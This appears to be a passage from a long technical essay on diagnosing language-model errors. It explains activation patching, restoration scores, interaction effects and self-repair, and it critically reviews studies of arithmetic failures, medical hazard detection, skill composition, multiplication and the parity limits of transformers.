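Philosophers and computer scientists call the first kind sufficient and the second contrastive. Each contrastive set here contains at least one feature from every sufficient set, and no smaller subset of it does. The same is true the other way round. Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that this holds for classifiers in general, drawing on Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty devices. The main step is to show that the sets must overlap. If a contrastive set shared no feature with some sufficient set, we could change the contrastive features while holding the sufficient ones constant, and the output would have to both change and stay the same.

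A complete list of the minimal repairs therefore gives the minimal sets of faults that guarantee the failure, and vice versa, without further experiments. In the receipt system with faults in stages A and B, the only minimal repair was to fix both, {A, B}. The minimal sets that guarantee the failure must then be {A} and {B}, so either fault alone would have made the total wrong.

When a feature has more than two values, some changes to it may alter a decision while others don't. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, illustrate this with a system that decides where to take a friend. On a freezing day, with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. If the day were hot, it would pick the beach, but if it were mild, it would still pick the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper call part of an input a necessary reason only if every change to it would alter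 the decision. The cinema decision has no necessary reason, and they prove that no method can find one for every decision.

In 147 + 255, the one-digit rule leaves the first digit of the answer to a coin toss. Replacing either the 4 or the 5 in the tens column with any other digit settles the carry, but replacing both may not. For example, 137 + 265 also makes 402, and its first digit is again a coin toss under the rule.

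## Intervening inside the model

The one-digit rule describes which sums a model gets wrong, but not which part of the model is responsible. To look for that part, researchers change the model's activations while it runs and check whether the answer changes. An intervention that turns a failed run into a successful one is called a restoration.

Most language models are transformers, neural networks whose layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total at each position, called the residual stream, which all later layers take as input.

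### Copying values from a successful run

The standard technique is activation patching, which replaces a model's internal values in one run with values from another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes three runs, which for a failure fit into a procedure like this:

1. Find two inputs that are as similar as possible, one that the model gets right and one that it gets wrong. Two wordings of the same question are ideal, because they have the same right answer.
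2. Run the model on the successful input and save its activations.
3. Run it on the failing input and record the output.
4. Run it on the failing input again, but replace the values at one site, such as one head in layer 10, with the saved ones. The later layers then compute as usual.
5. Measure how far the output has moved towards the right answer, and repeat at other sites.

A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Let *D* be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The measure of success is then:

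restoration = (*D*(patched) − *D*(failed)) / (*D*(successful) − *D*(failed))

*For What Reason?* (2026) normalises the logit difference in a similar way. Here is an invented example:

| Run | *D* | Restoration | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 3.0 | 1 | right |
| Failed | −2.0 | 0 | wrong |
| Failed, head A patched | −0.5 | 0.3 | wrong |
| Failed, head B patched | 1.0 | 0.6 | right |

A pass-or-fail score would not show the effect of head A. Probabilities can also mislead. If the model is choosing between only two tokens, increasing *D* by 1.5 raises the probability of the right answer from 38 to 73 per cent when *D* starts at −0.5, but from 0.2 to 1.1 per cent when it starts at −6. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends including at least one measure that is roughly linear in the logits.

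A negative score means the patch made things worse. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports scores above 1 for one model, StableLM-2, even when only the first layer was patched. It concludes that the patch was invalid and excludes the result. It also reports that earlier versions of the experiment failed without an error message.

Almost any disturbance can change a model's answer, so a patch that restores the correct answer needs a control. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) patches activations between correct and incorrect runs of the same prompt. One of its controls uses activations from a correct run of a different prompt, to test whether activations from any correct run would have the same effect. It also measures how often the model answers the prompt correctly when rerun without a patch, since some runs would have succeeded anyway. Another useful control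 is to patch the right values into the wrong layers or heads.

One can also patch in the opposite direction, copying values from the failed run into the successful one to see whether it breaks. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the two directions test different things. Restoring a failed run shows that the patched values were sufficient for success, while breaking a successful run shows that the original values were necessary. For example, in the case of the shopping receipt with faults in stages A and B, A's misreading would spoil a run in which B worked, but correcting A alone doesn't fix the run in which both are faulty.

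*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the difference between the two directions and calls this difference an interaction effect. In the example above, restoring head A raised *D* by 1.5. Suppose that copying head A's failed value into the successful run lowers *D* from 3 to −1, a loss of 4. The interaction is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is the part of the head's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model.

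The direction of patching can change which attention heads look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, using each direction. When the two inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.996). On a task where the inputs differed more, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

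### A repair that worked on one question

When asked "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, correctly chose 9.8 if the question was followed by "Answer:", but chose 9.11 if the question stood between "Q:" and "A:". Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, patched activations from the first format into the second.

Copying the output of a whole layer produced gibberish. Copying only the attention in layer 10 produced the right answer in all 1,000 runs, but doing the same in layer 9 or 11 did not work. The reverse patch made the model fail on the format it normally got right. Layer 10 has 32 heads. Sandoval reports that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough for the repair, but seven never were, and odd-numbered heads never worked. Sandoval concludes that the even heads compare numbers and the odd heads have other functions,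 and suggests that transformers may be organised this way in general.

The neighbouring layers and the odd heads are reasonable controls for the site. But the evidence is much weaker than 1,000 successes would suggest, because the model always took the most probable token, so running the same prompt 1,000 times amounts to a single observation. Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers. The model failed in the "Q:" format on only one of them, 10.9 and 10.11, and the patch did not help there. The paper describes the repair as working on 80 per cent of the pairs, but that counts three pairs that needed no repair, so the patch repaired one failure out of two.

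The paper is also inconsistent. One table gives a success rate of zero for a single head, while a figure shows every even-numbered head succeeding on its own. An appendix lists the "Q:" prompt as the one the model always gets right. The paper describes its patch sometimes as replacing attention weights and sometimes as replacing the heads' outputs. The difference matters because outputs carry information about the numbers, whereas weights only set where a head takes its information from. The "Q:" at the start of one prompt shifts all its later tokens. Sandoval nevertheless copied values between positions with the same number, so many positions received values computed for a different token.

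Sandoval's explanation of the eight-head threshold doesn't work either. Sandoval proposes that a correct comparison needs five particular features (patterns of activation), and that each even head contributes to two or three of them. Suppose one contributing head is enough to activate a feature. If every set of eight heads activates all five features, then each feature is missing from at most seven of the 16 even heads. A set of seven can then fail only if a feature is missing from exactly those seven heads. With five features, at most five of the 11,440 possible sets of seven can fail, yet Sandoval reports that seven heads are never enough.

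The even-odd pattern would need strong evidence, because a head's number is only a label. Renumbering the heads along with their weights would leave the model's output unchanged. The repair supports a much narrower claim, that changing the attention in layer 10 can change the answer to this one question. The repair doesn't explain why the model compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in the same "Q:" format.

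### Many patches, few general repairs

Patching many different failures gives better evidence. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) reworded 677 maths word problems without changing the answers, either by changing the names or by writing the numbers differently, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". Mistral-7B solved the original but not the reworded version in 45.1 per cent of pairs, Llama-3-8B in 33.5 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B in 28.8 per cent.

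For 60 of these failures per model, they patched activations from the original problem into the reworded one at the tokens that differed, one layer at a time. They counted a failure as recovered if patching at least one layer produced the right answer. In a separate experiment, they set the output of one component at a time to zero. They also tried repairs meant to work across many problems at once.

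| Model | Recovered by patching | Recovered by disabling one MLP | Best general repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43 of 60 (71.7%) | 46 of 60 | 27 of 222 (12.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 60 (5.0%) | 21 of 60 | 16 of 305 (5.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 60 (0.0%) | 29 of 60 | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

Han and colleagues infer that Llama's failures pass through a narrow bottleneck, while those of the other two models are spread across many layers. The middle column is hard to reconcile with this. Patching had fixed none of the Qwen failures, but disabling a single MLP fixed nearly half of them, and disabling the attention in a single layer fixed 24. Changing one layer was therefore often enough, and the failed patching search had ruled out only one kind of patch, at the positions and layers tried.

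Some of these recoveries, including some of Llama's 43, may be luck, because disabling an MLP supplies no information about the right answer and each failed problem was tested at many layers. If a random disturbance corrected a wrong answer only 2 per cent of the time, independently at each layer, trying 32 layers would still correct 48 per cent of the problems at least once. Patching in activations from unrelated problems at the same number of layers would show how many recoveries to expect by chance, but the main results do not include this comparison.

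The general repairs did far worse than patching on Llama. The best one added the average difference between the activations for original and reworded problems to every run. Fine-tuning layers 3 to 5 was almost as good, at 11.3 per cent. Patching has the advantage that it uses activations from a successful run on the same problem and can change a different layer each time, whereas a general repair has to make the same change for every problem. Each successful patch is so far like a counterfactual instance, and the general repair tests whether there is a relation behind the instances. For Llama, the average difference captured only a small part of that relation.

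Han and colleagues take the repair results as support for their classification, because the model with the most recoverable failures was also the easiest to repair. With three models, this match would occur by chance one time in three.

### Information that the output does not reflect

A model's activations can contain information that would have given the right answer even when its output is wrong. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this with 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which described a hazard such as a drug interaction or an overdose. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 65 of the hazards, or 45.1 per cent. A probe on the layer 23 activations reached an AUROC of 98.2 per cent, which is the probability that it ranks a random hazard above a random harmless case.

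The gap of 53 percentage points that Basu and colleagues describe between the model's knowledge and its actions compares two different measures, since one is about ranking pairs and the other is the share of hazards detected. The 45.1 per cent detection rate also depends on a keyword search that missed many warnings, for example when the model recommended contacting the patient's doctor instead of addressing the patient directly. A refined search raised the rate to 72.9 per cent, so the model had detected about 40 of the 79 hazards first counted as missed.

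The probe's score may also be inflated. A single physician wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only which collection a case came from would therefore have an AUROC of about 83 per cent. Some gap probably remains after these corrections, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers then tried to correct the output in four ways. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, which computes partly through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that users can turn up or down. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a limited number of features, and raised the features associated with hazards. The remaining two took the average difference between the activations for detected and missed hazards and added it to the model's activations, one in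 layer 22 and the other in layer 23.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts turned off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts turned off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, random features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
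| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The random controls are the most useful part of the study. In Steerling-8B, the targeted intervention corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards, but turning off random concepts corrected 26. The strongest intervention in layer 23 had no random control because computing time ran out. At half that strength, the chosen direction had a net gain of 10 cases and a random one had a net loss of 6, so the direction probably does matter. The chosen direction still left 60 of the 79 recorded misses uncorrected. Since about half of the 79 were not real misses, some of the corrections may only be changes of wording that the keyword search picked up.

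The zeros are suspicious because an autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, so putting its version back into the model should affect at least a few borderline cases, even with random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but the edit may instead never have taken effect, like the silent failures in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*. A positive control, an edit known to change the output, could have ruled this out.

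Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that the activations of two small models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, contained a signal of whether the reasoning had gone wrong. But on problems that the models sometimes solved, replacing the activations in a wrong attempt with those from a correct one lowered accuracy. The paper concludes that the signal only reflects the state of the reasoning and doesn't affect it. This is plausible but doesn't quite follow from the result, because the replacement activations may have clashed with the rest of the wrong attempt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists such incompatibility among the reasons a failed patch doesn't prove that a variable is irrelevant.

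### Skills that work alone and fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) has the most careful controls of the four studies. It uses small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. Each skill is a block of 20 vectors placed before the input, and training changes only these vectors, not the model's weights. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. Other skills edit a name or a total in a record.

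When both blocks went in front of the input in a single call, no model averaged more than 7.6 per cent accuracy. When the model applied one skill and then received its own output as the input for the other, average accuracy was between 88.2 and 100 per cent. The second arrangement allows more computation and writes out the intermediate result, so the comparison doesn't isolate what goes wrong in a single call. Single calls did work when they combined the digit skills with operations that had appeared beside them in training, with a median accuracy of 100 per cent.

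In many of the digit failures, the effect of the first skill disappeared. The researchers tried to restore it by copying the residual stream from a run in which that skill worked. They chose the best layer and position for this patch using one group of inputs and measured accuracy on another. In the three smaller models, the patch raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cases. Each case was one pair of skills from one round of training. In 18 of the 19, accuracy was also at least 10 points higher than with a patch from a run with the wrong first skill.

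These are real restorations, but they don't identify a common cause. The best site varied from case to case, and with one site fixed for each model, the patch outperformed every control in only 7 of 39 cases. That result is not directly comparable with the 19 of 30, because this test measured the logits for the first digit rather than the accuracy of whole answers. Disabling the values from which a probe could best read the first skill had no effect on that skill in any of 32 cases.

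In 12 of the 19 cases where patching succeeded, the source run already contained an answer that determined the right one. For example, if the second skill was to invert every digit, the source run might have computed the exact inverse of the right answer. A patch like that may work by supplying most of the solution, without fixing the step that went wrong.

Another test prevented the rest of the model from attending to the second skill's block. If that block were suppressing the first skill, removing access to it should have helped, but the first skill did not recover in any of the 22 cases. The tokens after the block kept their original position numbers, though, so the change also left an empty gap of 20 positions in front of the input. Such a gap alone suppressed 63 of the 66 skills tested. The test therefore violated Woodward's requirement that an intervention affect the outcome only through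 the factor in question.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* reports that its tests found no shared mechanism. It adds that this result does not show the cause is spread throughout the model, since the cause could lie at a site nobody tested.

### Why a repair may not reveal the cause

A restoration can lead us to blame the wrong component. In the receipt system, replacing stage C's output with the output from a correct run fixes the total every time, although only A and B are faulty. Similarly, copying a transformer's whole residual stream after the last layer from a successful run always reproduces the successful output, because the output depends on nothing else. A restoration shows that the patched values are enough to produce the right answer from that point on, but the error may have arisen there or anywhere earlier.

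*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) therefore does not attribute the effect to any particular component when patching the whole residual stream succeeds. That patch combines the layer's attention, its MLP and everything carried forward from earlier layers. Patching a single head or MLP is more specific, but components can depend on one another in ways that single changes don't reveal. Mueller (2024) describes two such problems in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*.

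In overdetermination, several causes are each enough to produce the same effect. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so removing one rock at a time reveals no cause. In a network, two neurons might each send a value of 5 to a unit whose output can't go above 5. Disabling either neuron leaves the output at 5, but disabling both reduces it to 0. The wrong total on the receipt is overdetermined too, because either fault alone would have made it wrong.

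Mueller acknowledges that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components' effects usually add together, so each component has some detectable effect of its own. This is a good reason to use a continuous measure.

The other difficulty is that dependence isn't always transitive. *C* can depend on *B*, and *B* on *A*, without *C* depending on *A*. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

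A small network can behave the same way. Suppose unit *B* copies the value of unit *A*, and the output is *B* − *A*.

| Change | *A* | *B* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Set *A* to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set *B* to 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

Changing *A* can change *B*, and changing *B* can change the output, even when changing *A* has no effect on the output. Someone who traces a failure backwards one link at a time could therefore blame a component that made no difference.

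Keeping only the components that affect the final output avoids that mistake but leaves gaps in the explanation. An earlier study of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, found a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists but did not find what activates that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the outcome and found a chain from features for individual numbers to features for lists of numbers, and then to features for increasing sequences. Mueller recommends keeping some of these local links but treating each as evidence only about the two components it connects.

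### Backups that take over

Networks can also compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Three attention heads play a large part in putting the right name into the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that disabling them only reduced the logit difference between the two names from 2.57 to 2.29, much less than their role would suggest.

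This is because eight other heads compensate. Their combined direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68 when the three main heads are disabled. Disabling the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Mueller compares this to a version of the story in which Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's has no effect but would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed.

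To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of disabling each head twice, once with the main heads working and once with them disabled. A head scores highly if its effect grows. Given one of the eight known backups and one other head, the score ranks the backup higher 94.1 per cent of the time. The best method that left the main heads working did so 66.5 per cent of the time.

They checked whether any damage of similar size would reveal the same backups. Disabling other sets of three heads, matched for harm and depth in the network, reduced the figure to about 40 per cent, no better than guessing. They also disabled the main heads while holding the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs, so that these could not compensate. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead. This is much stronger evidence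 of a causal role than a high score alone.

The evidence from other tasks is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests on new prompts, heads with higher scores tended to compensate more, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Self-repair could mislead someone investigating a failure. Suppose a head pushes the model towards a wrong answer and has a backup that does the same. Disabling the head would leave the error in place, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the head didn't contribute to it.

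### Joint changes and specific predictions

The obvious response is to change several components at once, but there are too many combinations to try them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Mueller suggests adding components to a set one at a time, and activating normally inactive components as well as disabling active ones. Gong and colleagues reduce the search by starting from a set of main heads, which must already have been found.

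Adding up the effects of single patches does not reliably predict the effect of making them together. In the same task with Mary and John, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with those from a different prompt did less damage than replacing only the 26 heads in the documented circuit. Some of the remaining heads must make the right answer less likely, either normally or once the circuit has stopped working. The researchers suggest measuring the interaction effects between patches as a warning. Where these are small, single patches are a reasonable guide to the effect of joint ones.

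*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking that patching the proposed components restores the behaviour, that disabling them destroys it, and that both results hold on examples not used in the search. The last check matters because a search over many layers and heads will usually find something that works on the examples it used. A harder test is to try the components on a different variant of the task.

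A patch is also more convincing if the explanation predicts exactly what it will do. In the experiment on carrying in Gemma-2-9B, most of the probability that the patch took away from 5 went to 6, the first digit to expect if the patched neurons represent the carry. A random disturbance might easily have made 5 less likely, but there would be no particular reason for it to make 6 more likely. Sandoval could test the even-heads account in a similar way, by taking the layer 10 attention from a question whose right answer is the second number and patching it into the question about 9.8 and 9.11. If the even heads carry the result of the comparison, the model should now choose 9.11, but if they only change how the model handles the format, it should still choose 9.8.

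## Changing the training, the representation or the architecture

Activation patching looks for the part of a trained model that produced an error. Explaining why training never produced a model that could do the task requires a different counterfactual. Researchers have to train and test another model with a different training signal, input format or architecture. These choices are hard to vary one at a time, because a format that suits one architecture may be useless for another. Two studies of multiplication reached nearly opposite explanations, largely because they held different choices fixed.

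### Learning to multiply without written steps

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads to multiply four-digit numbers. They used 80,800 training problems, with every number written units digit first. When trained only on questions and answers, the network got less than 1 per cent of new problems right, and training it for more than four times as long did not help.

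They then trained the same kind of network on the same problems, but with a worked solution between each question and its answer. After every pass through the data, they removed eight more tokens from the start of each solution, until only the question and the answer remained. This network got all 1,000 test problems right.

The method comes from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), which distinguishes between using written steps to guide the model during training and using them as a scratchpad when it answers. The successful network had no scratchpad in the test, so its advantage came from the guidance during training.

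To see what the failing network lacked, number the digits from the right, starting with 0, and call the digits of the two numbers *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ. As with addition, each position has a total *t*, an incoming carry *c* and an answer digit *s*:

*t*ₖ = the sum of all products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*
*u*ₖ = *t*ₖ + *c*ₖ, with *c*₀ = 0
*s*ₖ = *u*ₖ mod 10
*c*ₖ₊₁ = ⌊*u*ₖ / 10⌋

The running sum, *u*ₖ, contains everything that the later positions need to know about the earlier ones. Here is 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965:

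| Position | Products | Total | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 3×5 + 8×0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Looking one column ahead is enough for most additions, but in this multiplication the digit in position 3 depends on ten of the sixteen products, and the digit in position 6 depends on all of them. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency because an output depends on inputs far away in the sequence.

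With standard training, the network learned positions 0, 1 and 7 first and position 2 later, but never fully learned positions 3 to 6. It got about 81 per cent of digits right overall. If that figure covers only the digits of the answer, the middle four must average about 62 per cent, which is far better than guessing and means the network had learned something about them. It almost never got all four right at once.

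The successful network handles these positions with what Bai and colleagues call an attention tree. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about their product at the current position. For example, at *b*₂, two heads store *a*₁*b*₁ and *a*₀*b*₂. When the network generates an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the products it needs.

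Two measurements support this account. A probe could recover the running sum much more accurately from the successful network than from the failing one. Replacing one digit of the question also affected the answer digits it should in the successful network, while in the failing one the early digits did not affect the middle of the answer as they should. But the two networks were trained so differently that they differ in many ways, and the comparison alone can't identify which difference explains the failure.

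Bai and colleagues therefore ran a more specific test. They went back to training without worked solutions and added a second goal. Two heads in the second layer each got a simple linear readout, which had to predict the running sum at every position:

loss = error on the answer + λ × average of (readout − *u*ₖ)²

Here λ sets the weight of the new term. In the example above, a readout of 45 at position 3 would add a squared error of 16, because the running sum is 49. With this change the network reached 99 per cent accuracy. It learned the middle digits too, with position 5 coming last, and formed a similar attention tree.

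This is strong evidence that the small transformer was capable of the task and that the training signal made the difference. A larger network, with twelve layers and eight heads but the same training signal, also stayed at about 1 per cent.

The evidence that the network failed because it lacked long-range dependencies is weaker. The new term makes the network use distant digits, but it also trains it to predict an intermediate value whose last digit is the answer digit. A useful control would be to train the heads to predict something that requires the same distant digits but doesn't help with multiplication, such as their sum. If accuracy still rose, the network had lacked the links to distant digits; otherwise, it had needed the intermediate value.

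The title of Bai and colleagues' paper makes too broad a claim about transformers. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) reports 80.5 per cent accuracy on four-digit multiplication for a small GPT-style model trained on products of two-, three- and four-digit numbers. Bai and colleagues also chose the smallest multiplication on which standard training fails and the smallest network for which gradual removal works, so the difference between the two methods may be unusually large in their setting.

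They also cite a model with 2 billion parameters that "still plateaus at 95%" as evidence that size does not help. They don't say how long the numbers were, or whether the figure measures accuracy on digits or on whole answers. Their source, *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), draws the opposite conclusion. It reports that a model of that size does multi-digit arithmetic with almost 100 per cent accuracy when given enough training data. Even a score of 95 per cent would suggest that size or data helps a great deal.

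### The same problem on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that this diagnosis is mistaken. A child doing long multiplication on paper works with a few neighbouring digits at a time. Wei attributes the long-range dependency to writing the problem as a single row of symbols and using a model that must answer in a fixed number of layers.

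Wei's alternative starts with a grid. For two binary numbers of *n* bits each, the cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the product *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ, and *n* empty rows below leave room for carries. The grid then changes step by step under one rule. Every value outside column 0 moves one row down and one column to the left. In column 0, each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the quotient to the cell below. For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, this takes three steps:

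| Step | Column 0 (ones, twos, fours, eights) | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Column 0 now holds one 1 and one 8, which make 9.

Wei trained a network with 321 parameters to carry out this rule. The network computes each cell's next value from the three-by-three block of cells around it, rounds the result to a whole number, and repeats. The training examples were random intermediate states from multiplications of 2 to 6 bits, each paired with the correct next state. The trained network gave the exact answer to every test problem at every length up to 4,096 bits, or about 1,233 decimal digits. Wei tested 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths.

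Length makes so little difference because the rule keeps the value in every cell small. A cell in column 0 can keep at most 1, receive at most 1 from the next column and receive a carry of at most 1, so no cell holds more than 3. Longer numbers need more cells and more steps, but each step still involves the same small values. A network that has learned the correct update for every possible block can therefore multiply numbers of any length.

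However, much of the multiplication is done before the network starts. Long multiplication has three parts: multiplying digits, lining up the products and carrying. The grid supplies all the products, almost 17 million of them for two 4,096-bit numbers, and places them so that a diagonal shift lines them up. Each cell also has a second number, +1 if its value is even and −1 if it is odd, which makes the remainder after division by 2 easy to compute. The training data also contains the correct result of every step, whereas the failing transformer of Bai and colleagues was trained only on final answers.

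Wei also trained five other networks on the same grid with the same kind of examples, and all five dropped to zero accuracy on numbers longer than those in training. Two of the five could not have computed the rule at all, which weakens the comparison. One processes a single cell at a time, although a cell's next value depends on its neighbours. The other is a transformer without position information, so it has no way to determine which cells are neighbours.

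Wei reports that all of the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on single steps and failed only when applied repeatedly. These two networks can't have been right on every state, but they could still have scored well, because about three quarters of the training states were finished multiplications, which the correct update leaves unchanged.

The other three models are a fairer test. Two are transformers with position information, and the third, Mamba, reads the grid as one long sequence. Wei argues that the transformers fail because attention spreads over all the cells, so weights that work on the 72 cells of a 6-bit problem no longer work on the 512 cells of a 16-bit problem. A transformer that could attend only to neighbouring cells would have tested this directly.

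### What each experiment held fixed

| Network | Input | Training signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | digits in a row | answers | under 1% |
| Small transformer | digits in a row | answers and worked solutions, gradually removed | 100% |
| Small transformer | digits in a row | answers and running sums | 99% |
| Local network | grid of products | every next state | 100% up to 4,096 bits |
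| Five other networks | grid of products | every next state | 0% beyond the training lengths |

The first three rows vary the training signal and hold the architecture and input format fixed. The last two vary the architecture and hold the format and training signal fixed. "It would have learned with a better training signal" and "it would have learned with local processing on a grid" can both be true, because they have different foils. An engineer who must use a transformer needs the first answer, while one who can choose the format and the network may prefer the second.

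The results do not support a third claim, that the grid layout alone would have been enough, because Wei's experiment also changes the architecture, the training signal, the number base and the number of computing steps between the first row and the fourth. Training the local network on the grid with only final products would show whether it needs step-by-step instruction.

The two studies that disagree about long-range dependency use the term for different things. 3334 × 3000 is 10,002,000 and 3333 × 3000 is 9,999,000, so changing the last digit of one input can change the first digit of the answer from 1 to 0 when both answers are written with eight digits. This is true for any method of multiplying and any layout of the digits. Bai and colleagues call such a link between input and output a long-range dependency, and multiplication has long-range dependencies in that sense.

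Wei calls a dependency long-range when a single step of the computation has to reach across a long distance. No step does this on the grid, because information travels from cell to cell, and Wei explicitly excludes such gradual travel. In this sense, the dependency is a property of the layout and the architecture. But this doesn't make Bai and colleagues' diagnosis wrong, because a two-layer transformer has to connect distant digits in very few steps.

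Wei also argues that partial successes with transformers misled researchers into accepting the wrong diagnosis, but one of Wei's own examples counts against this. In 2024, Qiu and colleagues raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0 to 99.9 per cent by combining techniques such as reversing the answer's digits and training on short problems before long ones. Wei points out that this worked only at a fixed length. That objection is fair if the task is multiplication at any length, but Bai and colleagues set out to explain a failure at exactly four digits.

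### Parity, where the limit is a theorem

Some failures provably remain whatever the weights are, as long as certain conditions hold. The best-known example for transformers is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Changing any single bit changes the answer.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved a limit on how much one input symbol can affect a transformer's output. An attention head scores every position and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If all the scores lie between −*A* and *A* and the input has *n* symbols, then

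largest possible weight ≤ e²ᴬ / (*n* − 1)

With *A* = 1, no symbol can receive more than 7.4 per cent of a head's attention in an input of 101 symbols, or more than 0.74 per cent in one of 1,001. A change to one symbol may have a large effect at its own position, but it can reach other positions only through attention. Each layer can amplify the change by no more than a fixed factor, and the number of layers is fixed. The transformer computes its answer from the activations at the last position. Changing one symbol other than the last therefore changes those activations by at most *K*/*n*, where *K* depends on the weights but not on the length of the input.

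Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, but on long inputs the transformer's activations are almost the same for both. If its output changes smoothly with those activations, it must give both strings almost the same probability of being odd. Its predictions therefore become no better than chance when measured by cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability.

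The theorem limits the model's confidence but not its accuracy, because a model that gives the correct answer "odd" a probability of 0.5001 is still right. Hahn explained that proving an equally strong limit on accuracy for ordinary "soft" attention would have settled a long-standing problem in complexity theory. Hahn did prove that accuracy on long strings can't be better than chance for "hard" attention, in which each head attends only to its highest-scoring position.

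Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, used this gap to set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it gets parity right at every length. The first layer computes the share of 1s and uses it to mark the position whose number equals the count of 1s. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones, and the difference between them shows whether the marked position is odd or even. If *n* is even, counting a start marker, the size of the final score is 2 tanh(*c*)/*n*², where *c* is any positive constant. As Hahn's theorem requires, the probability given to the right answer approaches 0.5 as the input gets longer. With *c* = 1, it is 0.504 when *n* is 10 and 0.50004 when *n* is 100.

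Next they changed a premise. Transformers normally include layer normalisation, which rescales a set of activations to a standard spread:

normalised *x* = (*x* − mean) / √(variance + ε)

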